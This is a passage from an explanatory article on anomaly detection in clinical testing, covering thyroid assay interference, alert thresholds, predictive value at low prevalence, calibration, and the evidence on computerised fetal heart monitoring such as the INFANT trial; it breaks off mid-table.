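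Dilution produces a different pattern. If staff draw blood from or near a drip, the fluid lowers every blood count at once, and the counts recover in the next sample. Maucione and colleagues simulated this in more than a million sets of three consecutive blood counts from two American institutions and trained a model for each institution. The models achieved AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.96 when tested against expert reviews of real cases. At the chosen threshold, they detected only 40% and 35% of the contaminated samples, and about 81% of the samples they flagged were contaminated.

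These models can't detect the recovery until the next sample, so they can't stop a wrong result from reaching the doctor, but they are useful for measuring how often contamination happens. The method would also detect little in thyroid tests. In a typical contaminated sample, drip fluid made up 13% or 14% of the volume, which would lower a TSH of 2.0 to about 1.7. That drop is well within normal variation and would rarely change a decision.

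Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad also describe a study that applied anomaly detection to combinations of routine chemistry results. The method found unusual combinations even when every result was within its limits, as the Mahalanobis distance did for patient A.

### Antibodies and biotin

Interference is harder to detect than a swapped sample because the blood belongs to the right patient and the machine works normally.

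TSH is a large molecule, so the assay traps it between two antibodies. One fixes it to a surface and the other carries a label that gives off a signal, so more TSH produces a stronger signal. Some patients have antibodies that link the two test antibodies even when no TSH is present, which makes the result too high. Others have antibodies that block one of the test antibodies, which makes the result too low.

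T4 is too small for two antibodies to bind it at once, so in most free T4 tests the patient's T4 competes with labelled T4 for a limited number of binding sites. More T4 in the blood therefore means a weaker signal, and anything else that keeps the labelled T4 from binding makes free T4 look too high. The drug heparin also raises the reading, but it does so because it leads to the release of fatty acids in the tube, which push T4 off the proteins that carry it.

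In macro-TSH, the patient's antibodies attach to TSH. The combined particle is too large to leave the bloodstream and has no effect on the thyroid, but the test still measures it. The result looks the same as in subclinical hypothyroidism.

Imamura and colleagues looked for all these problems at a thyroid hospital in Kobe, Japan, between 2019 and 2023. They investigated results that didn't match the patient's symptoms, showed TSH and the thyroid hormones out of balance, or differed between assays. They confirmed 71 cases, but their breakdown of 53 for free T3, 11 for TSH and six for free T4 adds up to 70.

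These figures understate the problem. The team could not finish the investigation for 185 patients, and two assays had disagreed for 69 of them. Imamura and colleagues therefore think the true number may be about twice as high. It could be higher still, because they investigated only suspicious results. They found six cases of macro-TSH, whereas Spencer puts the frequency of antibodies to TSH at about 0.8%, or roughly 1,000 of these patients. Not every such antibody distorts the result, and some assays are less sensitive to them, but a gap that large suggests many cases went unnoticed.

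Spencer argues that only the doctor who ordered the test can suspect interference, since the laboratory rarely knows the patient's symptoms. The Kobe data partly contradict this. Among 48 patients with the three most common kinds of free T3 interference, doctors raised the suspicion in 17 and laboratory staff in the other 31. Most cases were noticed because the hormones were out of balance, which software can check. But doctors recognised all six cases of macro-TSH, some of them because TSH stayed high despite levothyroxine.

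Software might identify some of these cases from the size of the imbalance between TSH and free T4. One patient had a TSH of 26.5 and a free T4 of 1.13 ng/dL. If TSH rises 64-fold when free T4 halves, and the patient's usual TSH was 2.0, free T4 must have fallen by about 35%, from 1.74. That starting value is above the assay's upper limit of 1.7, so ordinary thyroid failure is an unlikely explanation. The same calculation suggests interference in two of the five patients who had results from before treatment. Because the strength of the feedback differs between people, the calculation can justify another test but not a diagnosis.

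Biotin, a vitamin sold as a supplement, causes an error that is harder to detect. Some assays use the strong bond between biotin and the protein streptavidin to hold the test antibodies in place. Extra biotin in the blood occupies the streptavidin and weakens the signal. A weak signal indicates low TSH in a TSH assay but high free T4 in a free T4 assay, so a healthy person can appear to have an overactive thyroid. The logic rules and a check for imbalance would both miss this error, because real hyperthyroidism also produces low TSH with high free T4. Manufacturers are redesigning their assays to remove the problem.

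For suspected interference, Campi and colleagues recommend repeating the test with a different assay, preferably a two-step one that washes away the rest of the blood before adding the labelled hormone. The laboratory can also dilute the sample to half strength. A genuine TSH reading should then fall by half, and a different result suggests interference.

Another method is to add polyethylene glycol, a chemical that makes antibodies and anything attached to them sink to the bottom of the tube. In the Kobe patients with macro-TSH, 4% to 17% of the TSH remained in the liquid, compared with 20% to 65% in normal samples. The cut-off has to suit the assay and the patients, because up to 70% of TSH can sink even without an interfering antibody.

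After an inexpensive first check, the Kobe hospital now re-measures every unbalanced result with a more reliable two-step assay before reporting it, so a false alarm leads only to another measurement. For biotin, the hospital still has to ask patients which supplements they take, and Campi and colleagues recommend repeating the test after the patient has stopped taking them.

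## Setting the threshold for a flag

An isolation forest may give a fetal heart trace a score of 0.71, and the threshold turns that score into a midwife's decision about whether to call an obstetrician. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, so the choice depends on how common the condition is and how much harm each error does.

### The contamination setting

Much anomaly detection software sets the threshold from a "contamination" value, the share of cases the user believes are anomalous. The default in PyOD's *API CheatSheet* is 0.1, regardless of the true share.

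A wrong threshold causes errors even if the detector ranks every patient perfectly. The default flags 10% of cases. On the Cardiotocography benchmark, where 466 of 2,114 traces count as abnormal, it would flag 211 and miss at least 255. Among 10,000 labours with 70 poor outcomes, it would flag 1,000 and raise at least 930 false alarms.

Scikit-learn replaced its default of 0.1 with an automatic setting, according to *sklearn.ensemble.IsolationForest*. The automatic setting flags scores above 0.5, which is the score of a point with an average path length. PyThresh, a companion to PyOD, has a range of methods that choose a threshold from the scores alone.

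*Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Perini, Bürkner and Klami, 2022) presents a method for estimating the share of anomalies in unlabelled data. The method scores each case with several detectors, groups cases with similar scores and estimates how many of the highest-scoring groups are anomalous. On 22 data sets, thresholds based on its average estimate worked better than several alternatives. But users still have to supply the probability that the data contain no anomalies and the probability that more than 15% of cases are anomalous.

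A method doesn't always perform best when set to flag the true share of outliers. In one simulation in *Nonparametric framework for the definition, adaptive detection and probabilistic interpretation of outliers* (2026), 5% of cases were outliers. The local outlier factor had an F1 of 0.41 when set to flag the true share, 0.31 when the share was a quarter too low and 0.28 when it was a quarter too high. A clustering method had an F1 of 0.78 with the low share and 0.70 with the true one, probably because flagging fewer cases removed more false alarms than correct flags.

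None of these methods takes account of harm. If 2% of babies in a hospital are short of oxygen and 2% of patients in a clinic have a slightly raised TSH, both would use the same contamination value, although missing a case is far worse in the hospital.

### How prevalence changes PPV

Suppose a detector tests *N* patients, a share *p* of whom have the condition. It correctly flags *N* × *p* × sensitivity of them and raises *N* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) false alarms. In the PPV, *N* cancels out:

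PPV = (*p* × sensitivity) / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

The table applies this formula to a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| Setting | Prevalence | PPV | False alarms per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardio benchmark, pathological trace | 9.6% | 49% | 1 |
| Thyroid clinic, any hypothyroidism | 7.4% | 42% | 1.4 |
| Thyroid clinic, overt hypothyroidism | 2.5% | 19% | 4.4 |
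| Labour, poor outcome for the baby | 0.7% | 6% | 16 |
| Labour, survival with severe brain injury | 0.14% | 1.2% | 79 |
| Newborn screening, congenital hypothyroidism | 0.03% | 0.3% | 333 |

The clinic figures come from the referred patients whose records were used to build the Annthyroid and Thyroid benchmarks. The 0.7% is the rate of poor outcomes in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, a trial by Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017). The brain injury rate is a UK figure from *Risk factors for a serious adverse outcome in neonates*. The usual estimates for congenital hypothyroidism range from one newborn in 2,000 to one in 4,000, and the table uses one in 3,000.

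The pattern is easier to see in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A flag multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 9 for this detector. In the labour trial, the odds of a poor outcome were about 1 to 142, so a flag would raise them to about 1 to 16.

For rare conditions, specificity has to be extremely high. At a prevalence of 0.7%, a detector with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of 99.4% for half its flags to be correct. In newborn screening, only 23% of flags would be correct even with a specificity of 99.9%.

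### Repeated looks

These calculations assume one test per patient, but false alarms add up over a labour. At 1% per five-minute window, the chance of at least one over 80 independent windows (six hours and 40 minutes) is

1 − 0.99⁸⁰ = 0.55

In practice the windows are correlated, especially if they overlap. *Rapid detection of fetal compromise using input length invariant deep learning* (Mendis, Palaniswami and colleagues, 2024) describes OxSys, which analyses 15-minute windows in five-minute steps.

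Suppose 1% of windows still cause a false alarm, but each false alarm has an 80% chance of continuing into the next window. A false alarm then lasts five windows on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm during the labour falls from 55% to 16%. The expected number of falsely flagged windows is 0.8 in both cases, but correlation groups them into fewer, longer runs. If the windows were perfectly correlated, the chance would be 1%.

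Correlation between windows also makes it less useful to wait for a second flag. Requiring two flags in a row would cut the chance of a false alarm from 55% to under 1% if windows were independent, but only from 16% to 13% with the 80% persistence. Extra windows also find fewer additional cases, because a detector that misses an ill baby in one window will probably miss it in the next.

*Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* describes a program that estimates each patient's probability of sepsis every hour. Waiting for repeated warnings within a set period before alerting staff worked well, raising specificity from 80% to 97% while lowering sensitivity from 93% to 88%. The published PPV of 96% implies that about half the test patients had sepsis. If 5% had it, PPV would be about 59%.

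False alarms also accumulate in thyroid testing, even though the tests are usually months apart. A healthy person with a 5% chance of an abnormal result on each test would have a 40% chance of at least one abnormal result in ten yearly tests if the results were independent. The real chance is lower because one person's TSH varies little, so the same few healthy people tend to be out of range each year.

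### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Let *p* now be one patient's probability of having the condition, *C*ₘ the harm of a miss and *C*ᶠ the harm of a false alarm, each compared with the right decision for that patient. The average harm of not flagging the patient is *p* × *C*ₘ, and the average harm of flagging is (1 − *p*) × *C*ᶠ. A flag is therefore worthwhile if

*p* × *C*ₘ > (1 − *p*) × *C*ᶠ

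Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) × *C*ₘ gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *C*ᶠ / *C*ₘ

The detector should flag a patient when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm (*C*ᶠ) divided by the harm of a miss (*C*ₘ). As a probability, this threshold is *C*ᶠ / (*C*ᶠ + *C*ₘ). If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is a 10% probability of disease.

The harm of a false alarm depends on what staff do after a flag, so one test can need several thresholds. The ratios below are invented to show how the rule works.

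| Test | Action after a flag | Harm of a miss, in false alarms | Flag above |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTG | Obstetrician reviews the trace | 200 | 0.5% |
| CTG | Emergency caesarean | 20 | 4.8% |
| Thyroid, adult | Repeat blood test | 50 | 2.0% |
| Thyroid, adult | Start levothyroxine | 2 | 33% |
| Thyroid, newborn | Repeat blood test | 1,000 | 0.1% |

With these ratios, an adult whose probability of overt hypothyroidism is 19% should have another blood test but shouldn't start treatment yet. A newborn with a probability of 0.3% should also have another test, although more than 300 healthy babies would be retested for each one with the condition. So a low PPV can be acceptable if missing a case is very harmful and the next step is mild.

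In the first row, the average labour's 0.7% risk is above the threshold, so without a detector an obstetrician should review every trace. With the detector that has 90% sensitivity and specificity, unflagged labours would have a risk of about 0.08%, and the obstetrician could skip their traces.

Missing a problem in a single CTG window does less harm than missing it throughout labour, because the detector may find it five minutes later. A threshold for single windows should account for the harm of that delay, which is small for a slow decline but can be serious in a sudden emergency.

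The rule can also help choose between published operating points. Mendis and colleagues trained a neural network on the CTU-UHB recordings to recognise babies with a cord pH below 7.05. It scored each recording after 15 minutes and then every five minutes up to an hour, each time using all the trace so far. The table applies the network's results to one hour of monitoring in 10,000 labours, 70 of which end in a poor outcome.

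| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Cases found | False alarms | PPV | Extra false alarms per extra case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27.5% | 19 | 497 | 3.7% | 26 |
| 10% | 45.0% | 32 | 993 | 3.1% | 41 |
| 15% | 56.5% | 40 | 1,490 | 2.6% | 62 |
| 20% | 65.0% | 46 | 1,986 | 2.2% | 83 |

Each additional case detected brings more false alarms than the last. If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the 10% setting is best, because moving to 15% adds 62 false alarms per extra case detected. If a miss is only 20 times as harmful, none of the four settings is worthwhile. These numbers are rough, since the data set had only 40 babies with a low pH, and a low pH is not the same as a poor outcome.

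### Turning a score into a probability

The cost rule requires a probability of disease, and an anomaly score is not one. PyOD has a function that converts scores into "probabilities", but by default it only rescales them so that the lowest training score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, regardless of how many babies were ill. If the training scores run from 0.35 to 0.75, a trace that scores 0.71 gets a probability of 0.90. If the archive had also contained a trace that scored 0.95, the first trace would get 0.60.

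Calibration matches scores to how often patients with those scores turn out to be ill. The simplest method is to group labelled patients by score and count. If 40 of 1,000 labours with scores between 0.70 and 0.75 had a poor outcome, a new trace in that range gets a probability of 4%. Another method, Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bs*)))

where *s* is the score and the developers choose *a* and *b* to fit the labelled outcomes. The curve can only rise or only fall, which may be wrong for anomaly scores, since some of the strangest traces come from healthy babies who are wide awake.

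Calibration requires examples of the disease, which removes part of the appeal of anomaly detection. Only about 70 in 10,000 labours have poor outcomes.

The probabilities also have to reflect how common abnormal traces are where staff use the program. Suppose a program is well calibrated on the Cardio benchmark, where 9.6% of traces are abnormal, and gives a trace a 50% probability of being abnormal. On a ward where only 0.7% of traces were abnormal, but the abnormal and normal traces were otherwise like those in the benchmark, the correct probability would be about 6%.

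Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give a real example of poor calibration. A model called ADNEX estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. Among 894 women outside its training data, there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold should be 10%, but the threshold that minimised total harm in these women was 6%.

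A model can rank patients well despite such errors. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but relying on the new probabilities would mean advising against extensive surgery even for women who almost certainly had cancer.

### The dispute over putting numbers on harm

Many researchers don't compare the harms at all. In the review by Gebeyehu and colleagues, 25 of 117 studies reported only an AUROC. Others choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. This gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, but it isn't a neutral choice, because for a well-calibrated program it sets the threshold at the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.7%, that means treating a miss as 142 times as harmful as a false alarm. On the Cardio benchmark, it means treating a miss as about nine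 times as harmful.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should be set for medical reasons rather than to maximise a statistic. They also reject fixed targets such as "at least 90% sensitivity", because the same target can correspond to very different thresholds depending on specificity and prevalence.

Doctors disagree about the relative harms. When clinicians from several countries discussed ADNEX, their thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold implies that a miss is 19 times as harmful as unnecessary extensive surgery, while a 40% threshold implies that it is only 1.5 times as harmful. Patients' preferences differ too. The comparison is even harder in labour, because the mother has the operation after a false alarm while a miss mainly harms the baby. Expressing such a judgment as a single ratio can make it look more exact than it is.

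But every threshold implies some ratio, and leaving it unstated makes it harder for patients and doctors to challenge. A sensible compromise is to test the detector over the whole range of ratios that people find reasonable. Van Calster and colleagues recommend doing this with net benefit:

Net benefit = (correct flags / *N*) − (false alarms / *N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

where *t* is the threshold probability. At 10%, ADNEX correctly flagged 414 of the 894 women and raised 164 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.44. Giving every woman extensive surgery would score 0.43. The difference looks tiny because almost half the women had cancer, but it is equivalent to sparing about 13 in every 100 women unnecessary extensive surgery without missing any more cancers.

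At every threshold from 5% to 40%, ADNEX had a higher net benefit than operating extensively on everyone or on no one, so the clinicians' disagreement doesn't affect whether the model is useful. If a fetal heart detector helped only at some of the disputed ratios, a hospital would have to choose a ratio before using it.

### AUROC and precision-recall measures

For rare conditions, some researchers prefer precision-recall measures such as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC, also written AUCPR). Precision is another name for PPV, and recall for sensitivity. Random scoring gives an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence, which would be 0.096 on Cardio and 0.007 in the labour trial.

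*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that AUPRC is not generally the better measure for rare conditions. The two measures give different weight to errors depending on where they fall in the ranking. Supporters of AUPRC say that AUROC makes detectors of rare conditions look too good, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 can indeed have a PPV of 6%.

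Suppose a detector ranks ten patients from most to least suspicious and places the two ill patients second and sixth. An improved version could move either of them up one place.

| Places of the ill patients | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd and 6th | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 1st and 6th | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 2nd and 5th | 0.75 | 0.45 |

(AUPRC here is the average of the PPVs at the two ill patients' places.)

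Both corrections raise AUROC equally, but the one at the top of the ranking raises AUPRC much more. AUPRC therefore suits a laboratory that can follow up only its few most suspicious results. It is a poor fit for labour, where staff are most likely to miss the ill babies with unremarkable scores.

AUPRC can also favour groups in which the disease is more common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%. When they chose changes that raised AUPRC, results improved mostly for the 5% group, and in one version they got worse for the 1% group. On real data, the effect was clearer when the groups' prevalences differed more. Since thyroid disease is several times more common in women, selecting a detector by AUPRC might improve results mainly for women.

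Neither area can determine a threshold or show whether a detector is worth using. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the journal version of Van Calster and colleagues' guidance, recommends reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit, and a plot of predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. Of the 32 measures it assesses, F1 is the only one that fails both criteria, which concern whether a measure rewards correct probabilities and whether it properly accounts for the consequences of errors.

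### Alerts for unusual treatment decisions

An early hospital study shows how much the threshold can affect a comparison. In *Conditional anomaly detection methods for patient-management alert systems* (2008, online 2026), Valko, Cooper and colleagues looked for unusual decisions rather than unusual patients. Their detector used 43 measurements to learn when doctors at a Pittsburgh hospital ordered an antibody test for a dangerous reaction to heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They created known errors by reversing the doctors' decisions about the test in past records, then compared the detector with the hospital's existing rules.

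| Method | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 136 | 1,752 | 7.2% |
| Detector | 84 | 453 | 15.6% |

Valko and colleagues emphasise that the detector doubled the PPV, but it found 52 fewer errors than the rules. The data contained 274 orders for the test. If those were the reversed decisions, sensitivity was about 50% for the rules and 31% for the detector.

The detector raised 1,299 fewer false alerts than the rules, or 25 fewer for each additional error it missed. At this threshold, it is better only if a missed error is less than 25 times as harmful as a false alert. The reaction can be fatal, while a false alert may lead only to an unnecessary blood test, so the rules could well be better. However, the study's ROC curve suggests that with a lower threshold the detector would find more errors than the rules for the same number of false alerts.

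The reversed decisions are also an imperfect substitute for real mistakes. If a doctor had wrongly failed to order the test, an alert about it would count as false.

The same group later asked specialists to judge alerts about real decisions. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) used records of 4,486 heart surgery patients and covered hundreds of drugs and laboratory tests. The anomaly score was 1 minus the estimated probability of the doctor's decision, given the patient's condition. The alert score was the lower of the anomaly scores on two successive days, so a decision that was unusual on only one day got a low score.

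Three specialists judged each of 222 alerts, and a majority found 121 of them (55%) useful. The share rose from 25% for the lowest alert scores to 66% for scores above 0.8. A score above 0.8 means that, by the program's estimate, doctors would make the same decision for fewer than one in five similar patients, so even very unusual decisions were often reasonable. The researchers included extra high-scoring alerts in the review, so the 55% probably overstates how often alerts would be useful on a ward.

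One useful alert was for a patient who had been taking levothyroxine before surgery. The hospital's order covered one week, but the patient stayed longer and nobody renewed it. A false alert recommended continuing heparin for a patient who was bleeding, because doctors had recorded the bleeding only in their written notes, which the program didn't use.

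## Misses and false alarms in fetal monitoring

If staff miss a warning on a CTG, labour carries on as before. The fetus may recover by itself, or acid may keep building up in its blood until the baby is born with a brain injury or dies. If staff respond to a false alarm, the mother bears most of the harm. They may turn her on her side or stop her oxytocin, which does little harm, and then test a drop of blood from the baby's scalp for acidity. If they are still worried, they deliver the baby with forceps or a suction cup, or by caesarean.

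Hospitals notice misses more than false alarms, because a baby's death usually leads to an investigation, while a healthy baby born by an unnecessary caesarean appears to have been saved by it. Randomised trials are the best way to count both errors, because researchers can compare the numbers of injured babies and operations in two similar groups of women.

### Continuous CTG or listening at intervals

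The main alternative to continuous CTG is for a midwife to listen to the fetal heart with a handheld device. Midwives listen at least every 15 minutes in the first stage of labour and every five minutes in the second, according to *Suitability of equipment and technology used for continuous fetal heart rate monitoring* (2021), a report by HSSIB, England's health safety investigators.

The Cochrane review *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* (2017) pools the results of 12 trials that compared the two methods. A risk ratio below 1 in the table means the event was less common with continuous CTG.

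| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Number in the trials | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures in the newborn | 0.50 (0.31–0.80) | 32,386 | Moderate |
| Death during or soon after labour | 0.86 (0.59–1.23) | 33,513 | Low |
| Cerebral palsy | 1.75 (0.84–3.63) | 13,252 | Low |
| Acidic cord blood | 0.92 (0.27–3.11) | 2,494 | Very low |
| Caesarean | 1.63 (1.29–2.07) | 18,861 | Low |
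| Instrumental birth | 1.15 (1.01–1.33) | 18,615 | Low |

Continuous CTG halved the rate of seizures, which can be a sign of brain injury, but made no clear difference to deaths or cerebral palsy. Deaths were rare, at about one in 300 births, so the trials could have missed a worthwhile reduction.

About one baby in 500 had seizures. If the two groups were of similar size, the rates were roughly 2.7 per 1,000 with intermittent listening and 1.3 per 1,000 with CTG, or one fewer baby with seizures for every 750 women monitored with CTG. The number of extra caesareans depends on the caesarean rate with intermittent listening. If that rate is 5%, a risk ratio of 1.63 adds about 32 caesareans per 1,000 women, or 24 for each baby spared seizures. If it is 10%, there are 47 extra caesareans for each baby spared seizures.

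Nobody knows what the seizures lead to, so it is unclear whether that trade-off is worthwhile. Cochrane suggests tracing the babies from these trials, who are now adults, to find out whether fewer seizures led to better health later.

The trials are also a poor guide to a modern ward. Most date from before 1994, and only two were of high quality. One trial from 1985 included almost 13,000 of the women, all of whom had one-to-one care from a midwife throughout labour. Intermittent listening is probably safer with one-to-one care than when one midwife looks after several women.

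### The INFANT trial

CTG may have a poor record because people misread the traces. If so, a program that reads them consistently should prevent some injuries and some needless operations. Brocklehurst and colleagues tested this idea in the INFANT trial, which recruited women at 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland between 2010 and 2013.

All 24 units already used Guardian, a system that displays CTGs on a screen without interpreting them. The INFANT software ran on top of Guardian. It measured the five standard features of the trace, assessed the overall pattern, and gave a blue, yellow or red alert, with red the most serious. It didn't recommend any action.

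The researchers randomly assigned 47,062 women to have the software switched on or off and analysed the results of 46,042. Their main outcome combined death, moderate or severe encephalopathy, and a stay of at least 48 hours in the neonatal unit with signs of trouble at birth.

| Outcome | Software on | Software off |
|---|---|---|
| Any poor outcome for the baby | 172 of 23,263 (0.7%) | 171 of 23,351 (0.7%) |
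| Death | 7 | 6 |
| Encephalopathy needing cooling | 18 | 21 |
| Neonatal unit stay with signs of trouble at birth | 147 | 144 |
| Caesarean | 24.4% | 23.8% |
| Instrumental birth | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| Scalp blood sampling | 10.3% | 9.5% |

The risk ratio for a poor outcome was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Parents of 6,707 children also answered a questionnaire about development at age two, and the average scores were almost identical (98.0 with the software and 97.2 without).

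With the software, staff took scalp blood from the babies of about one more woman in every 124, a statistically significant increase. Forceps, suction and caesarean births at least partly due to fetal distress were also slightly more common, at 26.0% against 25.1%, though that difference could be due to chance. Brocklehurst and colleagues had expected the software to reduce unnecessary intervention by recognising normal traces, but they found no sign that it did.

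Despite its size, the trial provides limited evidence about the worst injuries, because about 85% of the poor outcomes were stays in the neonatal unit. For encephalopathy that needed cooling, the confidence interval ran from a 54% reduction to a 61% increase, so the data are consistent with either a large benefit or a large harm.

### How many alerts could have been right

The software gave an alert in almost every labour. The table shows how many women had each kind of alert, and the highest positive predictive value (PPV) that kind could have had if all 172 poor outcomes had followed an alert of that kind.

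| Alert | Women with at least one | Highest possible PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 21,950 (97.5%) | 0.8% |
| Yellow | 16,765 (74.5%) | 1.0% |
| Red | 2,335 (10.8%) | 7.4% |

The PPV of 7.4% for red alerts is 172 / 2,335, which assumes that all 172 babies had a red alert. Some must not have had one, so the real PPV was probably well below 7.4%. If red alerts had been unrelated to the outcome, about 19 of the 172 babies would have had one by chance, and the PPV would have been 0.8%.

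This way of counting can understate the software's PPV, because a red alert that led staff to deliver a baby in time counts as false. The other half of the trial provides a check, since staff there never saw the alerts. The researchers ran the software on those traces afterwards and found that 2,413 women would have had a red alert. With 171 poor outcomes, the PPV could have been at most 7.1%, nearly the same as in the group whose staff saw the alerts. Staff could still act on the trace itself, so this check is only partial.

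An obstetrician on the research team also reviewed 473 readable traces with a red alert to see what had set off the last one.

| Cause of the last red alert | Traces |
|---|---|
| A valid concern about the fetus | 276 (58%) |
| The mother's heart rate | 128 (27%) |
| Accelerations misread as something else | 36 (8%) |
| Other | 33 (7%) |

The 58% and 7% figures differ because the first measures whether the trace was read correctly and the second measures whether an ill baby was found. In most of the 276 cases, the trace was abnormal but the baby was well.

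Better signal filtering would help to a limited extent. If these traces are typical, about 1,360 women would still have had a red alert even if filtering had removed every invalid one, and PPV could not have exceeded 13%. Alerts set off by the mother's pulse could have shown staff that the monitor wasn't picking up the baby's heartbeat, but a message to check the sensor would have been more useful.

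One person judged these traces, and experts often disagree about abnormal ones, so another reviewer might have put the 58% noticeably higher or lower.

### Harm after staff had seen the problem

A panel of an obstetrician, a neonatologist and a midwife reviewed the care of 71 babies in the INFANT trial who had a bad outcome and metabolic acidaemia. They judged that better care might have prevented the outcome in 27 cases (38%), 14 with the software and 13 without. Brocklehurst and colleagues report that in most of these cases, staff seemed to have recognised the abnormal trace but then made the wrong decision about it.

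If recognition failed in fewer than half of the 27 cases, perfect recognition could have helped at most 13 of the 71 babies, or 18%. The trial's main result doesn't rule out a benefit of that size, since its confidence interval extends down to a risk ratio of 0.82. So the software may have prevented a few injuries, too few for the trial to detect, but it could not have prevented most of them.

The finding rests on only 27 cases, and the researchers left the details to a later paper. The panel also knew that each baby had done badly, which makes it easier to see what staff should have done.

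### Official investigations of missed traces

Official investigations in England point to failures at both stages. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) reviewed 138 completed investigations of serious harm in maternity units and counted 238 findings that mentioned cardiotocography (CTG). It also cites a Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists report on babies born in 2015, which identified 409 babies whose outcomes might have been different with different heart monitoring care.

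Some failures came from the equipment and how well staff knew it, rather than from misread traces. Investigators from HSIB (now HSSIB) visited five hospital trusts and found CTG machines without a battery, so monitoring stopped whenever staff moved a woman between wards, and abnormalities could go undetected. Staff knew the basics of their machines but often couldn't explain every function or symbol on them. The trusts tested midwives on interpreting traces, but none checked whether they could operate the equipment. In its reply to HSIB, NHS England agreed to require training on the equipment.

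Intermittent listening also fails, so replacing CTG with a handheld device would not end missed warnings. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, examined 92 births in which the baby died or suffered serious brain damage, all in midwife-led units. Patient Safety Learning's *Poor foetal monitoring a leading cause of death in babies in England* reports that monitoring was inadequate in 45 of them (49%). Midwives in these units mostly care for low-risk women, for whom the usual method is listening at intervals.

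The midwife Donna Ockenden led the largest recent inquiry, in Nottingham. Her team reviewed the cases of more than 2,500 families, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Ockenden review into maternity services at Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2026). *Nottingham Maternity Report 2026*, a summary by the law firm Geldards, reports 162 potentially avoidable deaths between 2012 and 2025, including 94 stillbirths and 62 deaths of newborns. Reviewers found fault with the care of half the babies who survived an injury from oxygen shortage, according to grades reported by another law firm, Lanyon Bowdler.

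Misread traces and the use of oxytocin were both recurring causes of harm. *The Nottingham Ockenden report (2026)* (Quarterly Medical Law Review, 2026) describes staff starting or continuing oxytocin when contractions were already too frequent or the CTG was pathological, which led to several stillbirths and cases of encephalopathy. In these cases the warning was already on the trace, so software that only highlighted it in red would have helped only if staff hadn't noticed it. A rule that linked the trace to the oxytocin pump and prompted staff to stop the drug might have helped more.

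These investigations concentrated on cases in which a baby or mother had died or come to harm, so they can't show how often staff misread traces when the baby was fine, or how many women had an operation they didn't need. A hospital that responded by intervening earlier in every doubtful case would probably have fewer misses and more unnecessary caesareans. The next inquiry would include the remaining misses but not the unnecessary caesareans.

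### Objections to the INFANT result

The INFANT software measures the same features that midwives look for, using an approach that its developers were already comparing with experts in 1995. A neural network trained on the outcomes of many thousands of births might detect patterns that neither the software nor the staff could see, so the trial's results may not apply to all software. But the same staff would be using the network, and the outcomes it was meant to prevent would still be rare. Reading old traces better than clinicians would not show that it prevents injuries on a ward.

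The software also analysed only the trace. A doctor who sees a doubtful pattern will consider how long labour has lasted, how fast it is progressing and whether the baby has passed meconium (its first stool) into the fluid around it. The same decelerations may justify a caesarean if birth is hours away but not if it is minutes away. Brocklehurst and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest that later software use such information.

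A third objection is that staff learned from the software. The same midwives and doctors looked after women in both groups, so they may have become better at reading traces even when it was switched off, which would have improved the comparison group's results and hidden a benefit. Brocklehurst and colleagues foresaw this problem, but they expected some clinicians to be naturally poor at recognising patterns and to need the software every time. Staff behaviour also continued to differ between the groups. Among women who had any yellow alerts, the alerts were 13% less frequent when staff could see them, perhaps because staff responded by reducing oxytocin. Learning may have reduced the difference between the groups, but it is unlikely to have hidden a large one.

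Two other trials don't change this conclusion much. Decision support made no difference to acidaemia in a trial of 7,730 women whose babies had electrical heart monitoring through a scalp electrode. A Bulgarian trial suggested a benefit, but it had only 220 women. NIHR, the British research body that funded INFANT, advised maternity units to look for other ways to improve recognition and decisions rather than buy such software. The advice was reasonable for programs that analyse only the heart rate, but it predates the current generation of neural networks.

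### False reassurance before labour

A program can also do harm by wrongly classifying a trace as normal. The best evidence on this concerns the Dawes-Redman system, which more than 120 British hospitals use for traces recorded before labour. A trace passes if it meets all ten criteria within an hour. Otherwise, the system advises staff to ask an expert.

In *Performance evaluation of computerized antepartum fetal heart rate monitoring*, Davis Jones, Albert and colleagues (2025) examined traces recorded at an Oxford hospital in the 48 hours before birth. They matched 1,658 traces from pregnancies with a bad outcome, such as stillbirth, acidaemia or a very low Apgar score, with 1,658 from pregnancies that ended well.

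| | Bad outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria not met | 301 | 155 |
| Criteria met | 1,357 | 1,503 |

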